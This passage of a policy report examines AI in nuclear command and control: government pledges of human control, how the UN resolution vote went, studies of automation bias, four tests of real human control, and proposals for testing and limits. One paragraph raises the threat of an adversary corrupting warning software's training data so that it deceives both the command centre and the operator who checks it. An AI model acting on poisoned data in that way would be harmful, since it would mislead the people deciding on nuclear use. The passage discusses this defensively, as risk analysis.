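A list of possible reactions is easier to defend. If repeated runs produce a Chinese response that nobody on the staff had considered, planners can judge whether it makes sense, much as RAND's analysts did with their different versions of Ivan. Panda and Reddie see similar value in models that write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might reply, or search the notes of a human wargame for moments when players' actions did not match their stated reasons. Experts can check this work before a crisis, and a bad suggestion wastes some of their time.

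## Human control: what the rules require and what people do with machine advice

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that a person will still make the decision to launch when software is used in nuclear command. These promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but most are vague about the software used to inform a leader about the situation and the options.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

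The United States already uses older, rule-based AI in early warning to combine data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The paper summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, some from government, who thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following written rules. They could not tell whether the military was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

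Machine learning also affects nuclear targeting indirectly. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to sort satellite images. Much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, is based on those images. A planner whose own software contains no AI may therefore be using images that a program selected.

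General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration among its modernisation efforts at the command's annual symposium, as Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported. In a related project in 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to Agahi. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile.

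Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser (not the Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's instructions), writes in *On the Precipice* (2026) that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Scharre and Depp judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, although some work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continues.

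Claims that AI is already deeply integrated into the American nuclear command system rest mostly on inference. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* found contractors advertising for AI engineers to work at Strategic Command, including one to simplify command and control and another to work on the nuclear deterrence mission. The advertisements are good evidence that contractors expect to do such work, but they don't show what the engineers will build or whether any of it will reach the warning centres. Even less is publicly known about other countries' systems.

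### What governments have promised

The best-known American commitment to human control is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, and Cotton repeated it in 2025. Congress added a statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Britain, France and the United States made a joint pledge in a paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a shorter statement in November 2024. The UN General Assembly followed a year later with a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

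| Commitment | Key wording | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | A person stays "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a president's order to start or end nuclear use | Information and execution |
| Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information and execution |
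| US Congress, fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| United States and China, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| UN resolution, 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | The whole command system |

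A leader who picks from a list that software wrote, based on an attack assessment that software also made, would satisfy the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on. The American, British and French pledges of 2022 are stronger because they include the word "informing", which covers warning and advice. But "in the loop" does not specify what the person has to do, so an officer who forwards a machine's assessment without being able to check it still counts.

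The UN resolution is the broadest of the five texts and has the least support from the states it addresses. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

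Britain and France thus voted against a resolution that quotes their own pledge. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that they and the United States objected because the resolution did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states run and disclose their command systems. These objections to the drafting are arguable, but the resolution, though not legally binding, also asks states to publish their doctrines and creates an expectation that they will explain themselves, which secretive governments have reason to avoid.

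Russia has made no comparable pledge. It opposed the resolution, arguing that the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The Federation of American Scientists found indications that Russian officials hold views similar to those of the states that have made such a pledge. A formal Russian pledge would have to address Perimeter and whether a crew following a checklist in a bunker counts as human control.

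The changes in 2026 were mostly diplomatic. On 19 October India told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had stayed away from the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

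In the US Senate, Elissa Slotkin proposed a ban on using AI to launch a nuclear first strike, and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed requiring a human in the loop for AI targeting. The New Republic says Gillibrand's bill would probably add little more than a new person to push the button. That criticism would be fair unless the law also required that the person have time and information.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

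In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist at Stanford University, brought a series of lawsuits against the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and other officials. He argued that launch on warning was unconstitutional because it left too little time for anyone with lawful authority to decide. He reasoned that if officials could only react to what the computers reported, the government had in effect handed the power to start a war to machines and the people who ran them.

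None of the cases reached a trial on that argument. A federal district court treated it as a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, and in 1988 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld a dismissal. The courts therefore did not decide whether a president had enough time or whether the computers' role was lawful.

The weakest part of Johnson's case was that the president could always decline to launch. The government could answer that having a capability is different from deciding to use it, and that no machine was authorised to fire anything. Johnson's strongest argument was that legal authority means little to someone who has no time to use it. A judge would have struggled to test this because the evidence about warning times and procedures was secret. Anyone assessing whether human control is real would still need that evidence, and the courts have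 left it to Congress and the executive to ask for it.

### What a human decision leaves open

The president's options come from other people, and increasingly through software. Long describes how the black book, a paper handbook, could turn into an adviser in small steps. Its contents might first move to a tablet, then gain three-dimensional displays and links to databases. The program might next offer information it inferred the president wanted, and finally recommend a course of action with its pros and cons. Each step sounds reasonable. By the end, the president still decides, but a program determines what the president sees first and which drawbacks are listed.

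The wording on a screen can matter as much as the data. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the second adds a guess about intent and a signal to hurry, and a busy official may not notice these additions.

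Even when humans make every decision, software can change the result by affecting which officials are consulted and which reports they read. Hays lists the risk that a program rerouting messages around damaged links could accidentally bypass a senior official. He calls this partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, since the remaining officials would make decisions that were not meant to be theirs. Another program might sort incoming reports by urgency and rank a doubtful sensor reading so low that nobody reads it.

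### What people do with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it may be wrong. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those with only the instruments missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

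Professionals made similar mistakes. In a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, a simulator displayed a false engine-fire message but no other sign of a fire. The pilots shut down the engine, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. This is worrying for nuclear warning because an officer might sincerely but wrongly say that a second source had confirmed an attack. The study also found that pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

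Experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and that of the most experienced fell from 82 per cent to 46. Radiologists see thousands of scans and eventually learn which of their readings were right. Warning officers lack comparable experience because none has ever seen a real nuclear attack on a screen.

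*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change the answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI. The experiment also varied how well tested and reliable the adviser was said to be. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how confidently the adviser was described also affected whether people changed their answers.

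A short training course could make things worse by moving officers from mild distrust to misplaced confidence. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft with nothing at stake, so the exact shape of the curve may not hold for missile-warning crews.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked more than 500 people to identify targets in briefly shown images as enemies or civilians, and to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. The participants had little reason to trust their first answers because the images were hard to remember. That limits the comparison with a trained officer, though a president shown a brief and unfamiliar picture of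 an attack might be in a similar position.

A human check could be much weaker if the officer sees only the program's conclusion. As a rough illustration, suppose an officer with independent evidence would catch 95 of every 100 false alarms and let 5 through. If an officer without that evidence accepts the program's conclusion two times in three, about 67 would get through, even though both systems have a human in the loop.

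#### The opposite error

People also ignore machines that are right. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. This is a particular risk with warning systems because nearly all their alarms are false. In 1958, the operators of the noisy Arctic radar stopped believing its alarms.

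Two military disasters show people trusting a machine too much and too little. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew, after its computer misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, so more trust in the machine's data would have helped them. Hays, however, treats the *Vincennes* as an example of automation speeding up a decision until people could not deliberate.

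So telling officers to be more sceptical is a poor remedy on its own, because they would believe fewer false alarms but ignore more real warnings. Better evidence about when the machine is wrong reduces both errors, but people need time to use it. Adding a person also does not reliably improve a good program. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

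That finding undermines the assumption that a system becomes safe once someone has to approve its output. It doesn't justify letting the machine decide on nuclear war. Most of the experiments had correct answers that researchers could use to score both the people and the machines, but a nuclear decision also depends on what a country should be willing to risk.

### Four tests of real control

A promise of human control is easier to judge when it is split into questions that an inspector, a legislator or a commander could answer:

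1. **Time:** can the person find out that the machine is wrong before having to act?
2. **Independent information:** does the person have evidence that did not pass through the same software?
3. **Alternatives:** can the person choose something other than what the machine recommends, including waiting, and see what would follow?
4. **Freedom to refuse:** does nothing happen if the person says no or says nothing, and can the person refuse without needing to prove the machine wrong?

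Suppose a commander starts briefing the president three minutes before it becomes too late to launch the silo missiles ahead of the incoming warheads. Software has combined the satellite and radar data and reports an attack with high confidence. The briefing takes a minute, and choosing an option and confirming the order take another, so the president has one minute to question whether the report is correct.

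The briefing fails the first test. In November 1979, specialists who had the sensor data took nearly six minutes to dismiss the alarm. A president hearing about the attack for the first time could not do the same in one minute. However, the deadline comes from the wish to launch before impact. If the president has already decided to ride out any attack, the three minutes no longer matter and the same briefing can pass.

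The second test depends on how the sensor sites' displays are designed. Under American procedure, staff confirm warnings by voice with the sensor sites, so a radar operator could report an empty screen. This check is valuable even if the call takes twenty seconds. But if the site's display uses the same program as the command centre to remove clutter, the operator is repeating the program's conclusion. An enemy who had corrupted the program's training data could then deceive both the command centre and the operator meant to check it.

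The president can legally wait or ask for other options, but whether that is practical depends on the briefing. A page that lists four strikes but not the option to wait makes delay look like a failure to decide. The page should show what would survive if the president waited, because the case for launching early depends on that figure. Hays similarly proposes that displays should present trade-offs between scenarios instead of a yes-or-no choice, and leave room for diplomatic and non-military responses.

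The president formally passes the fourth test, since no American missile launches without a positive order. The officers who supply the president's information may be in a weaker position. If the software rates an attack as highly likely, a duty officer who reports "low confidence" contradicts an expensive system in front of senior commanders and has perhaps a minute to explain why. Petrov contradicted his warning system in 1983, but he already distrusted it. A crew trained to trust its software would find that harder, so the tests have to cover everyone who informs the decision as well as the president.

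On these assumptions, the briefing would meet every commitment in the table above, on a plain reading, but would give the president almost no chance to discover a mistake.

### How software could lower the risk

The argument for more AI starts from the faults of the present system, in which people and older programs have mistaken the moon, a test message and a research rocket for signs of attack. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or spot readings that point to a broken sensor. Long thinks the added risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated process. He would also use intelligence on whether enemy forces were at high readiness to help judge how likely an attack was before the alarm.

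Software could also give leaders more time. If it cut the assessment of a warning from three minutes to one, the president could gain two minutes for questions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that leaders might instead have less time, because faster analysis encourages people to expect faster decisions. The president gains the two minutes only if the procedure reserves them. Otherwise, staff may use them to present more options, or commanders may start the decision sooner.

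Reducing false alarms can also lead to more mistaken launches, because leaders may become more willing to act on an alarm. In the earlier invented crisis, a false alarm passed every check in one hour out of 100,000, and an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real. A leader who required 95 per cent certainty would wait. Suppose better software cuts false alarms to one hour in a million. An alarm is then 99 per cent likely to be real, so the same leader launches. Mistaken launches rise from none to one per million hours of crisis.

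Under the leader's rule this is an improvement, since it also lets the country launch in time against real attacks, but someone who cares mainly about avoiding an accidental nuclear war would disagree. A leader who would have launched on any alarm, however, makes a tenth as many mistakes with the better software. Whether improved warning reduces the danger therefore depends partly on how much more readily people act on it. The benefit is clearest when the policy is still to wait after a warning.

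The case for using AI is stronger in work away from the launch decision. Software that predicts when a radio will fail, or finds a weakness in a network before an enemy does, makes it more likely that leaders can still send orders after an attack. That reduces the pressure to launch early. Long also sees a use for AI in drafting new options and bomber routes, where staff can check the output. But he thinks it is risky to let a program redesign an attack in progress, even with presidential approval.

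Mistakes in the underlying data would remain. Agahi cites the American use of AI in targeting during the 2026 war against Iran, and the strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The example doesn't show what AI contributed, because a human analyst using the same bad intelligence could have chosen the same target. However, a faster process leaves fewer chances to notice the error.

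### Proposals for testing and limits

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard assessment before the Pentagon adds AI to nuclear systems. The assessment would measure how often a model produces made-up information, using data similar to what it would handle in service, and test its resistance to attack. It would also test the software with real operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The operator tests are the most useful addition, because a program can score well alone and still mislead the people using it.

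Tests of whether crews reject false alarms would need to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews accept fewer than 5 per cent of false alarms, examiners would need to run 59 independent false alarms, with crews rejecting every one. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299. The tests would also have to include realistic simulated attacks, or crews could pass by rejecting every warning. Crews usually know that they are in an exercise, which makes it easier to doubt a warning than it would be in a real alert, so a good result would still somewhat overstate how reliably they would reject real false alarms.

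The memo would have the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office run the assessment with Strategic Command. Both know the systems, but the Office exists partly to spread AI through the military, and Strategic Command wants to use it. Hays recommends independent audits, including teams that try to make the software fail. An examiner outside both organisations, with access to classified data and authority to delay a system, would be more credible. One possible model is the operational test office that found faults in the planning software.

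Useful limits would also cover how a tool is used after approval. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report proposes "firebreaks", rules that prevent a tool introduced for maintenance or monitoring from gradually becoming part of decision-making without a new review and authorisation. In the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, for example, a ranking of options added for planners could easily appear on the leader's screen as well.

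The Federation's 2025 workshop recommended that officials compare AI with cheaper ways to gain time before buying it for that purpose. Software might give a president another minute or two to decide, while a rule against launching silo missiles before a nuclear explosion would remove the deadline. AI may still be worth having for other reasons, but it is hard to justify as the main answer to a time limit that policy creates.

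International limits are harder to check. Satellites can count silos but can't show whether a program wrote a leader's briefing, and no state will hand over its warning software for inspection. Hays suggests agreements banning fully automated launch and requiring a human in the loop. Long calls agreements on human decision-making "the lowest-hanging fruit". A more informative declaration would cover the four tests, including roughly how long a leader would have, whether a warning needs a source outside the main software, and what happens if the leader does not answer. States may refuse to publish the decision time, since an enemy could learn from it how quickly an attack would have to arrive. They would give away little by disclosing what happens if the leader does not answer, and a country that needs a positive order before every launch would state that it would not launch.
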